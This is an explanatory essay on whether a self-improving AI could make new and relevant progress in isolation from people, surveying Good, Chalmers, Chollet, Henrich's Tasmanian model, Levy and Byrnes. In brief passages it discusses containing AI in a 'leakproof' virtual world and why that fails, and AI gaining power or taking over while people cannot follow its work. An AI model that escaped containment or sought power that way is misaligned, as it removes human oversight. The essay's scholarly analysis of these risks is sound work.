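# Can a self-improving AI make new and relevant progress without people?

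## What the question asks

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI systems, including itself, and each gain makes the next easier. Many forecasts of a sudden leap to superhuman AI rely on this process, and many of them assume that the AI could carry it out alone. Critics argue that an AI cut off from people would run out of ideas, go astray, or produce results that mean nothing to anyone. These loosely related arguments can be called "the vacuum objection". The dispute is hard to settle partly because "alone", "new" and "relevant" each have several meanings, and a system can qualify under one meaning but not another.

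### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for a leap in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and he called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, but he declined to guess what principles those designs would follow.

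Good compares the machine with the cleverest individual. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use a higher standard, systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". The difference matters because people rarely design advanced machines alone. They work together in laboratories and industries, so a machine could outthink each engineer in a firm and still be less capable than the firm as a whole.

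Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) reconstructs the argument as numbered premises. There will be AI of human level; soon after that there will be AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and soon after that AI++, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise assumes that no disaster, unwillingness or deliberate prevention gets in the way. The argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++. Suppose the first AI+, called AI₁, is more intelligent than its maker by a margin δ. If every AIₙ can build an AIₙ₊₁ that exceeds it by at least δ, enough steps lead to AI++. This requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He grants that the thesis may be false. Perhaps a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next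 generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded forever, those gains come to about 21%, so there would be no intelligence explosion.

So not every machine that improves itself is on the path Good described. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reserves the word "recursive" for a system that "gets better at getting better". He excludes a program that rewrites other programs to run faster and is then applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more the gains stop. Buying more memory does not count either, though engineering a faster kind of memory would.

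An intelligence explosion is the runaway growth in machine intelligence that recursive self-improvement might cause. A fast takeoff is the narrower forecast that AI will go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman within months or less. Good's steps do not imply a particular speed. Chalmers used "soon after" to mean "within decades", but noted that some people expect the last step to take days.

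Each machine in Good's chain has to be better than the one before, but Good's steps leave out who makes that comparison and what the machine is better at. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines a system as improving itself when it helps produce a better version of itself or of its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". An evaluator is anything that scores a candidate result, whether a proof checker, a test suite, an experiment, another model or a person.

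In an endnote to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) called the question of when a machine should reinforce itself important, and he offered a criterion for machines that sort objects into classes. Such a machine should reinforce a sorting if the objects in each class are also alike in properties that it did not use to sort them. This is an ingenious internal check, but it is much harder to see what equivalent check would show that a machine had become a better scientist.

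People also have more to do in the 1962 essay than in the steps of 1965. They build a machine with the latent intelligence of a "baby Newton", educate it, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An editor of the volume added in square brackets that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very hard fields, such as psychical research, because their clues come from experiences that do not translate into machine language.

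The question "better at what?" is no easier to answer. Yampolskiy points out that a change to a general-purpose system may help in one area and hurt in another, which makes it hard to call the new version an improvement. Chalmers avoids having to define intelligence by splitting it into two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have G. Programming skill might be such a capacity. H is a capacity we care about, such as the capacity to do science. If G explodes, H explodes too, but only to the extent that the two are correlated. Chalmers finds a correlation more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy, and regards neither as trivial. The vacuum objection challenges this link between G and H. A critic can accept that a machine left to itself would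 become ever better at building machines, and still doubt that its other capacities would improve much.

### Four meanings of "without people"

A system might work without human data, without human judgement during the run, without human labour and institutions, or without a human audience. These are separate conditions, and hardly any real system meets more than one or two.

Working without human data means learning nothing from what people have written, drawn or recorded. A language model trained on human text does not meet this condition, even if nobody intervenes after training. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that such models have absorbed human notions of what is interesting along with the facts. Chen and colleagues use the potentially misleading label "zero-data" for a form of self-play in which a system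 learns from problems that it sets itself, but the system starts as a base model, which has usually been trained on a large part of the internet. The vacuum objection in its purest form is about a machine quite unlike today's language models, so it does not apply to them and their successes cannot refute it.

People can be more or less involved in judging improvements during the run, and Chen and colleagues separate three cases. In the first, a person reviews each change before the system adopts it, as in AI-assisted coding. In the second, an automatic signal does the scoring, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In the third, called a closed loop, the system proposes, checks and adopts its own improvements without people. Nearly all the papers in their survey study systems whose outcomes people still audit, though they warn that outsiders see only what the leading laboratories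 choose to publish about their own practice. Even a closed loop usually relies on human judgement from before the run, because people wrote the tests. Chen and colleagues therefore also distinguish a system that improves against a fixed, external evaluator from one that also rewrites its own criteria for improvement. Only the second kind no longer relies on human judgement in any strong sense, and they find very little work on it.

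Doing without human labour and institutions is the hardest condition to meet in practice, because software needs chips, electricity, buildings and somebody to pay for them. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a way this dependence might end, in which software minds send blueprints to robot factories, the factories make better computers and robots, and the people outside, too slow to follow, play a smaller and smaller part. Until something like that exists, a system can run for months without a human decision and still depend on the work of a very large number of people.

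A machine has no human audience if no person sees, uses or understands its results. This can happen without anyone intending it. Hutter imagines a society of software minds that keeps getting faster and more intelligent while people watch from outside. Such a society would have good reason to compress its information, and maximally compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise, so the people watching might see only noise. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion would then have happened for them at all.

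Chalmers describes what would come closest to meeting all four conditions at once, a "leakproof" virtual world that holds AI systems and lets no information out. He proposed it as a safety measure and then criticized it. To keep the systems from exploiting human psychology, their makers would also have to keep information from getting in, so the systems could have no human texts. Some information would get in anyway, since people designed the world, and nobody could observe the world without letting information out. Chalmers concludes that a truly leakproof arrangement is "impossible, or at least pointless", because an AI must have some effect on us to be useful or interesting to us. This also narrows the vacuum objection. If isolation includes having no audience, then "it would produce nothing of use to us" is true by definition, whatever machines can do. The objection is worth arguing about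 only where people could in principle look at the results. In 2015, Yampolskiy listed as an open question whether recursive self-improvement can run at all in isolation, without the internet, other AI agents or people.

### New to whom

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished psychological creativity, which produces an idea new to the person who has it, from historical creativity, which produces an idea that, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had before. Good's 1962 essay gives an example. A computer program proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle AOB are equal by showing that AOB is congruent to its mirror image, BOA. Good thought this proof was better than anything the programmers would have come up with. It was new to the program and, if Good was right, to the programmers, but Pappus of Alexandria had given the same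 proof some sixteen centuries earlier.

In what follows, a result is *novel* if it is not already in the record, which is the historical sense of the word, and is also not a routine variation on what is there. An isolated system has no access to the record, so it cannot tell whether its own results are discoveries or rediscoveries, and it could spend a great deal of effort rediscovering results like Pappus's.

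Hughes and colleagues offer a definition that does without a historical record and puts an observer in its place. They call a system open-ended if the things it produces, one after another, are both novel and learnable to that observer. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting item T after studying the first t items, and E for the average over chance. The output is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is some still later T′ with

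E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Somebody who stops studying at any point will always meet something harder to predict further on. The output is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Having studied more of what came before always helps with what comes next.

The requirements of novelty and learnability exclude different kinds of worthless output. A television showing pure static is learnable, because the viewer soon works out that every pattern is equally likely, but after that it shows nothing new. If someone keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new channel, each switch may surprise the viewer, but there is nothing to learn because the old channels are no guide to the next one.

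Whether a system is open-ended then depends on who observes it. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could find the designs novel but learn nothing from them, a student of aerospace engineering would find them both novel and learnable, and a superintelligent alien might understand them all and find nothing new. The same holds for AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players. Expert players see moves that they would hardly have considered, study them and improve, but an oracle that already knew perfect play would learn nothing from the program. Hughes and colleagues say that systems stay open-ended only while they can "educate" their observers. They treat people as the most important observers, for reasons of usefulness and safety, but say that the definition allows a system to be its own observer. The definition therefore does not settle the dispute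 over isolation, but it does show how both sides could be right, since a system might go on surprising and teaching itself long after people could no longer follow it.

Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be open-ended up to some time horizon, so "for ever" doesn't have to be taken literally. Their example is AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

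### Relevant to whom

Truth and newness are cheap. Here is a sum:

48,210,937,756,604,118,293 + 70,335,918,002,467,551,906 = 118,546,855,759,071,670,199.

The sum of two random 20-digit numbers is true, a machine can check it instantly, and almost certainly nobody has ever written it down. There are about 4 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers to add. A computer that had done a billion billion of these sums every second since the Big Bang would have finished about one in ten thousand. A closed loop could keep producing them indefinitely, all correct and nearly all new, but nobody would want them. The work is in choosing which results to produce. Hutter gives the related example of a library that contains all possible books, which as a whole holds no information.

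The sums are routine variations, so they are not novel in the full sense. The definition of Hughes and colleagues gives the same result, because an observer who has learned addition has nothing more to learn from another sum. But a theorem can be true, deep, surprising and unlike anything in the record, and still be of no use or interest to anyone. Hughes and colleagues worry that an open-ended system exploring all of mathematics, or all proteins, may end up producing obscure theorems and useless molecules.

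*Relevant* means of use or interest to someone, so its meaning depends on who that is. A result may be relevant to people, as a vaccine would be, or a proof that mathematicians have been hoping for. It may be relevant to the system's own ability, as a more efficient way to train its successor would be, even if no human ever reads it. Or it may be relevant to the system's power in the world, as a way to break into other people's computers would be. Chalmers's list of the capacities whose explosion we might care about mixes these kinds of relevance, since it includes doing science and philosophy as well as creating weapons and taking over the world.

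An AI's work can interest people without making the AI more powerful. AlphaGo's moves fascinated Go players but gave the program no power outside the game. A system that grew more capable and powerful while its work bored or baffled everyone would be more worrying. If the vacuum objection shows only that people would find nothing of value in an isolated machine's output, it does not rule out such a system, and this matters a great deal for a fast takeoff.

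## The case that an isolated AI would make no progress that matters to us

No single author has argued for the whole of the vacuum objection. An AI researcher, a science-fiction writer, a philosopher and several anthropologists have each supplied a part of it, and they had different targets. Some wanted to refute the intelligence explosion, others only the idea that it would happen inside one great mind. In its strongest form, the combined argument runs like this:

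1. To keep making progress that is novel and relevant to people, a system needs new information, a standard for telling which results are worth having, and a variety of contributors who correct and recombine one another's work.
2. A system cut off from the world gets no new information. Everything it can work out was already implicit in what it started with.
3. Its standard of what is worth finding is at best a copy of human standards from the day its isolation began. Those standards change, and nothing inside the system can reveal that the copy is out of date.
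4. Human progress has come from societies. One system, or many copies of one system, lacks the variety that makes societies inventive.
5. So the progress of an isolated system will dry up, or drift away from anything that people can use.

We can call premises 2, 3 and 4 the arguments from information, standards and society. If premise 1 is true, any one of them is enough for the conclusion, so a defender of the isolated AI must answer all three or show that a system could do without one of the things on the list. The arguments also assume different kinds of isolation. An AI running a robot laboratory with no people in it would still learn new things about chemistry, so the argument from information doesn't apply to it, but it couldn't ask people which chemicals they wanted.

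### Nothing new comes in

The argument from information has a theorem behind it, the data-processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, X everything the system knows when its isolation begins, and Y whatever it later computes from X. Write I(A; B) for the amount of information that A carries about B. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

Thinking can't give an isolated AI any information about the world that its starting knowledge doesn't already contain. However intelligent the AI is, it can't work out whether a new virus broke out last week.

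The theorem limits how much a thinker can extract from its starting knowledge, but most thinkers are far from that limit. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in Uranus's motion that were already on record to calculate where an unknown planet had to be, and astronomers found Neptune close to that spot. In pure mathematics the theorem hardly matters, because the axioms already settle every provable statement and the hard part is finding the proof.

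*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to markets and bureaucracies, which make information widely available and let people reorganize and transform it. On this view, a model depends on what people have already made and put on the internet, which fits the argument from information. But Le Verrier also reorganized information that other people had collected, so this dependence doesn't mean that a model can find nothing new.

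*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, an early post on the forum LessWrong, argues that discovering anything truly new takes luck. It compares intelligence to a searchlight. A brighter light reaches further, but undiscovered things may also lie further and further apart, and an explosion requires the light's reach to grow faster than the gaps between them. Chalmers raised much the same doubt about his proportionality thesis. The post grants that intelligence has advantages over evolution, since it can plan ahead, run experiments and copy other people's solutions, but argues that both rely on "dumb luck" for anything truly new. It adds that the noisiness of the human brain may even help people make discoveries, because distracted people wander off the path that the evidence suggests and sometimes find something there.

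The post contains no measurements of the beam or the gaps, and one of its examples is out of date. The author asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and a commenter later replied that one now had. Lucky discoveries are also more likely with more attempts, and a fast machine can make a great many. But an isolated AI can only make lucky discoveries about things it has contact with, so it could not have discovered penicillin as Alexander Fleming did, when mould got into one of his culture plates.

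### Nobody to say what is worth finding

A system with plenty of information would still have to decide what to do with it. The philosopher Neil Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, points out that even choosing a restaurant involves an open-ended list of considerations, from price and distance to the weather and, in principle, the phase of the moon. Anything might bear on anything else, so a thinker needs rules of thumb for what to treat as relevant and when to stop looking, and faster processors don't remove that need. Levy is writing about thinking in general, but his point also raises the question of what would keep an isolated AI's rules of thumb in line with what people care about.

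In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. He attributes much recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. He accepts that the gains are real, but he doesn't think they show progress in the other abilities a system would need to improve itself exponentially. Something has to generate the signal that guides improvement, and something has to be able to change that signal. If the "self" is only the model, much of what improves it lies outside it, in the tests and the people who chose them. If the "self" includes the tests, the engineers and the company, then an organization with people in it is improving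 itself.

Salvaggio compares a fully closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, so that each pass amplifies the last until there is only a howl. He expects the tasks such a system picks to become more and more alike. AI agents today often run as many instances of the same trained model, and he argues that a loop of this kind needs more diverse input, which he calls difficult but not impossible. The comparison works best when nothing filters the loop's output. It fails for a loop with a proof checker that rejects every invalid proof, because errors no longer feed back into the system. But a proof checker doesn't choose which theorems to try, so the loop could stay free of errors and still narrow to a few kinds of problem. Salvaggio's worry about sameness resembles model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when models train on their predecessors' output, and experiments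 can test how severe that loss is.

An isolated AI could work from an old copy of human wishes for a long time and still produce things that people wanted, because wishes for health, food and comfort change slowly. People can also judge many results by their effects without understanding them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example that shows this, although he used it for a different purpose. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he imagines showing somebody in 1517 the design for an air conditioner. That person would not recognize it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure, but they would have noticed that the room was cool.

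Standards in science change much faster, because each discovery alters which questions are worth asking. An AI isolated with the scientific interests of 1900 might have spent years studying the ether, the substance that physicists then thought carried light. The argument from standards is therefore stronger for research than for practical inventions, and it gets stronger the longer the isolation lasts.

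### Progress as the work of societies

The argument from society has the most defenders. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, published one of its best-known versions in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and rejected the picture of it as a brain in a jar that could grow without limit whatever its surroundings. Florent Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes, and disputes, a passage in which Chollet describes how a scientist making a breakthrough relies on computers, other researchers, paper notes and mathematical notation. Chollet suggests that the scientist's own thinking may matter no more to the process than a single transistor does to a chip. He concluded that civilization is what improves itself, and that it has been doing so for a long time.

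To support this, he claimed that none of the billions of people who have lived so far has designed an intelligence greater than their own. If civilization as a whole eventually builds a superhuman AI, Chollet expected that AI, like a person, to be able to contribute to the next advance but not to make it alone. He did not claim that AI would leave the pace of research unchanged. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he says that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck, because "no system exists in isolation". Chollet's conclusion is therefore weaker than the vacuum objection, since he rules out an explosion but not all progress.

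Chollet also mentions children who grew up in the wild and, by his account, never developed human intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that we should expect this even if culture supplies rather little. Human visual cortex doesn't develop well without light, but that doesn't mean light contains the instructions for seeing. Other people were always around as human brains evolved, so there was no selection for brains that could develop without them. The wild children are therefore evidence of what human brains need, but they don't show that every possible mind needs the same.

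Ted Chiang, the science-fiction writer, came to a similar view in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay called "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, describes its subject as the worry that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves. Chiang thinks recursive self-improvement happens to human civilization as a whole and not to individuals, a line de Vries quotes and mostly agrees with in *Until Its Time Comes*. It happens because cognitive tools accumulate across a civilization. Arabic numerals, for example, let a schoolchild do long multiplication that would have been hard work in Roman numerals, though the child has the same kind of brain as the Romans had.

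Levy illustrates the argument with historical cases. In 1846 two British ships led by Sir John Franklin, who was on his fourth Arctic journey, became stuck in the ice off King William Island. The expedition was well equipped, and the local Netsilik Inuit considered the island rich in resources, but every member of the expedition died. A little over fifty years later, Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island and survived because the Netsilik taught him how. Arctic peoples knew, for example, how to build a snow house that stayed above 10°C inside when it was below −25°C outside, with walls cold enough not to melt.

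In 1861 members of the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia copied the cakes they had seen Aboriginal people make from the seeds of the nardoo plant. They ground the seeds and mixed the powder with water, but left out the roasting that came first. The cakes satisfied their hunger but depleted their vitamin B, and probably hastened their deaths.

Levy concludes from cases like these that humans succeed because of cumulative culture, the knowledge and skill that generations build up beyond what any individual could invent. He calls the common belief that a clever enough person can reason a way out of anything "the Martian model", after the novel and film about an astronaut who does so on Mars. If the model is wrong about humans, an AI more intelligent than us would not necessarily be better at solving problems.

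The expeditions show that capable adults could not reinvent a culture in the time they had, but they had a few seasons at most, and mistakes were often fatal. A mind that worked thousands of times faster and could try thousands of designs for a snow house might do much better. But it would need snow, or a very accurate simulation of snow, to try them, so here the argument from society depends on the argument from information.

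Levy also considers an AI that starts with all of our books, journals and newspapers. In a world that stood still, he says, this AI could equal us in culture and beat us in intelligence. But because the world keeps changing, the AI would need culture that had kept developing too. His argument applies well to an isolated model trained on human text, which would start with a great deal of human culture that became less useful as the world changed.

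Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas make the most recent version of this argument in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). They expect the next intelligence explosion to come from billions of people working with even larger numbers of AI agents, and they think the familiar picture of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. In their account, every earlier intelligence explosion produced a new social unit instead of a better individual brain. Primate intelligence grew with group size, language let knowledge pass down the generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any member's life. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand how they affected the economy, but the system he worked in did more than he could.

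Their main evidence about AI comes from their own research on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before answering. This reasoning often reads like a debate, with ideas questioned and checked from different points of view. When the researchers prompted for this kind of conversation and amplified it, the change in accuracy on hard problems led them to conclude that the debate causes part of the improvement. The models began to argue with themselves when training rewarded only accuracy.

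This finding supports the claim that good reasoning is social, but it weakens the case for needing people. If one model can hold a useful debate with itself, an isolated AI can get at least some of the benefits of a society. Evans and colleagues also note that an agent can split into copies, give them different tasks and combine the results. They still say that people remain part of the process, partly because no intelligence should regulate itself. That is a reason to want people involved, but it doesn't show that progress would stop without them.

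### What happened in Tasmania

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, has done the most to turn the argument from society into a testable theory. In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that whole societies produce innovations by acting as collective brains, mainly through lucky accidents, the recombination of existing ideas and small improvements. In LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna tells would-be innovators that it is better "to be social rather than smart".

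If this is right, a group that loses contact with others should stagnate or even lose skills, and Henrich thought he had found an example. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia around 6000 BCE, and the Aboriginal Tasmanians lived apart from other Aboriginal groups for about 8,000 years. Henrich argued that their tools became less complex during that time. *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* describes his model, in which people in large and small groups are equally good at learning, so differences in individual ability do not explain the loss.

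Suppose each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, typically by an amount α. Their results also vary, with a spread β, and now and then somebody surpasses the person they copied. The average skill of the group, z, then changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having an exceptional learner for the next generation to copy, which increases with group size because a larger group is more likely to include one. For a skill with α = 7β, the two balance at about 620 learners. A group of 300 would lose 0.72β each generation, while a group of 4,000 would gain 1.87β. Harder skills have a larger α, so they need a larger group to sustain them.

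Researchers disagree about nearly every part of this. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, tested the model under more cautious assumptions and found that it largely held up. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, a review, reports that others have found a much smaller effect of population size under more realistic assumptions. It also mentions small populations with highly complex technologies as counterevidence.

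Vaesen later became one of the theory's main critics. The models' mathematics may be sound, but Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that the archaeology doesn't fit them. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) lists the Tasmanian record among the evidence against the models. The Tasmanians did stop making simple bone tools, but *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports from a review of the archaeology that they also made more complex things after their isolation began, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) answered the critics in the same journal, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, and the dispute continues.

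*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* also reports an experiment in which participants made paper planes after learning from the planes of one, two or four earlier participants. Of these three groups, flight distance improved over successive "generations" only in the group that learned from one person, and by about as much as for people who worked alone. Seeing more planes gave participants access to better designs, but may have overloaded their working memory. The result is evidence against a simple rule that more people means more progress. It is weaker evidence about AI systems, which can have much larger working memories than people.

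Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reviews studies in which larger populations have more complex tools, and others in which music and language do not evolve clearly faster in larger populations. It also reviews theoretical work suggesting that how a population is connected matters more than its size. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* adds that diversity has the most potential to increase innovation but can also hinder it. The Tasmanian case is too uncertain to show that isolation causes decline. There is better support for the more modest claim that progress depends on how varied and well connected a group is, which is also the claim that matters most for an isolated AI.

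### A civilization in a box

Chollet holds that progress is roughly linear, and that physics, for instance, advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. Crivello replies that civilization's growth has already been exponential, citing world population and output per person, which hardly changed for most of history and then shot up. Yudkowsky also cites world economic output, but he broadly agrees with Chollet that science has recently been advancing at a steady pace. He blames bureaucracy for this and would not expect it to hold back a single unified AI.

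Both sides can be right, since economic output and scientific discovery can grow at different rates. But even if only Crivello is right on this point, that affects only Chollet's claim about speed. The argument from society still stands, because the exponential growth would still come from a civilization.

Crivello's examples of individuals bear on that argument. Albert Einstein worked out special relativity while employed at a patent office, although plenty of professors had more time and better libraries. Isaac Newton made great advances at his family's country home while avoiding the plague. Crivello concludes that civilization moves as fast as its fastest member. Yudkowsky makes a related point with a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated online with guidance from four chess masters.

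These examples show that adding people doesn't always help much, and that one person can make a lot of progress alone. But Newton and Einstein had already learned the mathematics and physics of their day, and other people had to test and use what they found. Their situation was more like that of a model trained on human text and then left alone for a while than that of a machine that starts with nothing. Their examples suggest that a well-educated system could make important progress during a limited period of isolation. This is compatible with the strongest form of the vacuum objection, which is only that such progress eventually stops or drifts.

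Levy himself gives the most damaging reply to the argument from society. He sees no obstacle in principle to AIs having a cumulative culture of their own, and thinks they might even improve on ours, for example by adjusting which innovations spread or by testing new customs in simulations. Crivello observes that nobody would make only one copy of a successful AI, since its owners could run a million more. Together, these points mean that the isolated AI can be a whole society rather than a single mind, so the claim that progress belongs to societies no longer counts against it.

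Levy argues that human bias becomes useful when people disagree, since each person looks hard for flaws in the other's theory. A group that agrees from the start loses that benefit and tends to become more extreme. He therefore expects AIs to value human thinkers for their variety and to have a reason to let us flourish. He admits that AIs might find a way to simulate that variety instead, and he doesn't claim that his argument is decisive.

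Henrich's equation, though not designed for machines, can show what a group of AIs would need to make progress. Yudkowsky notes that every newborn human has to start from scratch, whereas software can copy knowledge directly. Perfect copying would make α zero, and then skill would rise in a group of any size. But if a million copies of an AI all tried the same things in the same way, β would also be close to zero, and the gains would almost vanish. Copies that had worked on different problems and reached different conclusions could add a lot, and developers could also train models that differed from the beginning. Nobody knows how much variety a sealed population of AIs could sustain, but that is an engineering question, and the argument from society no longer gives a general reason to expect failure.

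Copying does less to answer the other two arguments. A million copies can extract more from the starting information than one can, but they are still limited by it. The equation also depends on learners being able to recognize the most skilled person in the group, which is easy when the skill is making a bow and much harder when it is choosing a research problem. If all the copies have the same mistaken idea of what is worth finding, they will agree on the wrong expert to copy.

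Yudkowsky remarks that human civilization taught itself without learning from aliens, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has developed this into a fuller argument. It is a strong answer to the claim that progress always needs outside help. But people had a planet to observe and experiment on, so they were never short of new information, and they judged their results by their own needs. Human history is therefore evidence that a civilization of AIs with access to the physical world could make progress that mattered to the AIs. Whether it would also matter to us depends on how much the AIs shared our values.

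## The case that an isolated AI could do it

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that people built companies and went to the moon without outside help to teach them, assign tasks or keep the project on track. The human brain's learning algorithm must therefore be good enough to produce language, farming, science and rockets, given enough time and brains. An AI that ran the same kind of algorithm would not need people to make progress either.

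Byrnes thinks the algorithm is also fairly simple. On his account, the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm. It consists of about 100 million similar units and starts out random, so what it knows comes from learning. Even if this is wrong, the instructions for a whole brain fit into the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte. Little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, and our ancestors on the African savannah weren't selected for their ability to build rockets. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that AI researchers haven't found yet. He guesses that once they find it, training a human-level system might take one gaming graphics card. That guess matters for the speed of a takeoff, but the argument from human history doesn't depend on it.

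### Progress without a teacher

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes explains how people could make progress without outside help. Progress needs a supply of ideas, a way of selecting the good ones, and a way of building further ideas on those. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. They select ideas partly by what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether things fit together and make sense. People built nearly all of modern mathematics this way, before programs could check proofs. Discernment also improves with practice, even when nobody supplies the right answers.

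This is a direct reply to the argument from standards, because it describes a standard that can develop inside the group. Byrnes also uses it against the view that new data is the only real limit on an AI's knowledge. Some scientists have always learned far more from each measurement than others, and he attributes this to discernment.

Byrnes imagines a cynic answering that fields without hard external tests, such as moral philosophy and military strategy, have made no progress in fifty years. He calls this too strong but finds "a kernel of truth" in it. The concession matters because an isolated system would have to rely on discernment for a great many questions. Mathematics is also an unusually favorable example, because the mathematicians can check each other's proofs by hand and they enter the building with a sense of what is interesting, learned from other mathematicians.

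Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes imagines sealing up a country of actual geniuses with a virtual world to live in, for the equivalent of 100 years. He is sure that you would find entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy when you opened it. New philosophy is more plausible than new sciences, since a virtual world contains only what its makers put there. The geniuses are also presumably human, so other humans would probably care about their ideas.

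Byrnes largely accepts a scenario that ends with a superintelligence pursuing desires that people would find "bizarre and pointless". He therefore argues only that an isolated AI could keep making progress, not that its progress would be relevant to people.

### Why Byrnes exempts language models

Byrnes thinks that today's language models couldn't do any of this. He argues that most of their ability comes from imitating human text, which improves them quickly but limits them to roughly what humans already know. A person who doesn't understand a sentence can ask what it means, whereas a model trained on it learns to produce it in similar contexts. *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* similarly argues that a very large model could simulate human writers extremely accurately, but that its training data contains no superhuman writers to simulate.

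Byrnes also stresses that developers normally freeze a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before they release it. Suppose a model is trained to copy a game-playing program while that program improves from random play to expert play over a million steps. The program improves by changing its weights, but the copy would have to reproduce the effect of those changes with its own weights fixed, using only the text or moves in front of it. Byrnes accepts that a model might imitate a few steps of this kind of learning, but not a million. For the same reason, he doubts that a model could criticize and extend a wholly unfamiliar science if it had a textbook on the subject only in its context window, the text it is currently working on.

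Developers don't have to leave the weights frozen, though. One commenter pointed to work that the company Sakana AI published in February 2026, in which a second network turns a document into a small update to a model's weights almost instantly. Another critic suggested that a million copies of a model could each gather a week of experience, which developers could use to train its successor. This is a good objection to the comparison with humanity, because human knowledge also grew from one generation to the next. Byrnes expects the models to pass on their mistakes and get worse in the long run, a feedback problem like Salvaggio's, but he says we will find out soon enough.

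Developers now supplement imitation with reinforcement learning. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes argues that this has changed the models less than it seems, partly because reinforcement learning supplies little information. A model learns something from every word it imitates, whereas a pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. But that bit may give the model information that no human writer had, so counting bits understates what reinforcement learning can add.

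Byrnes acknowledged early in 2026 that language models could by then do things that would once have surprised him, though he still expected them to struggle far from their training data. If he is right about them, we can learn little from their failures about whether an AI could make progress in isolation, because they are the wrong kind of system. But his argument is about a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.

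### Wild children and deaf children

A reader of Byrnes's post objected that even the correct algorithm for a human brain would do nothing interesting by itself. Bright children who teach themselves from books still depend on the people who wrote them, and they learned to talk by copying adults. Like Chollet, the reader cited wild children, and knew of none who had become brilliant. No one invented language the way a computer scientist invents an algorithm. It probably grew over centuries or millennia among people who found talking useful, so an algorithm capable of producing language might need just as long.

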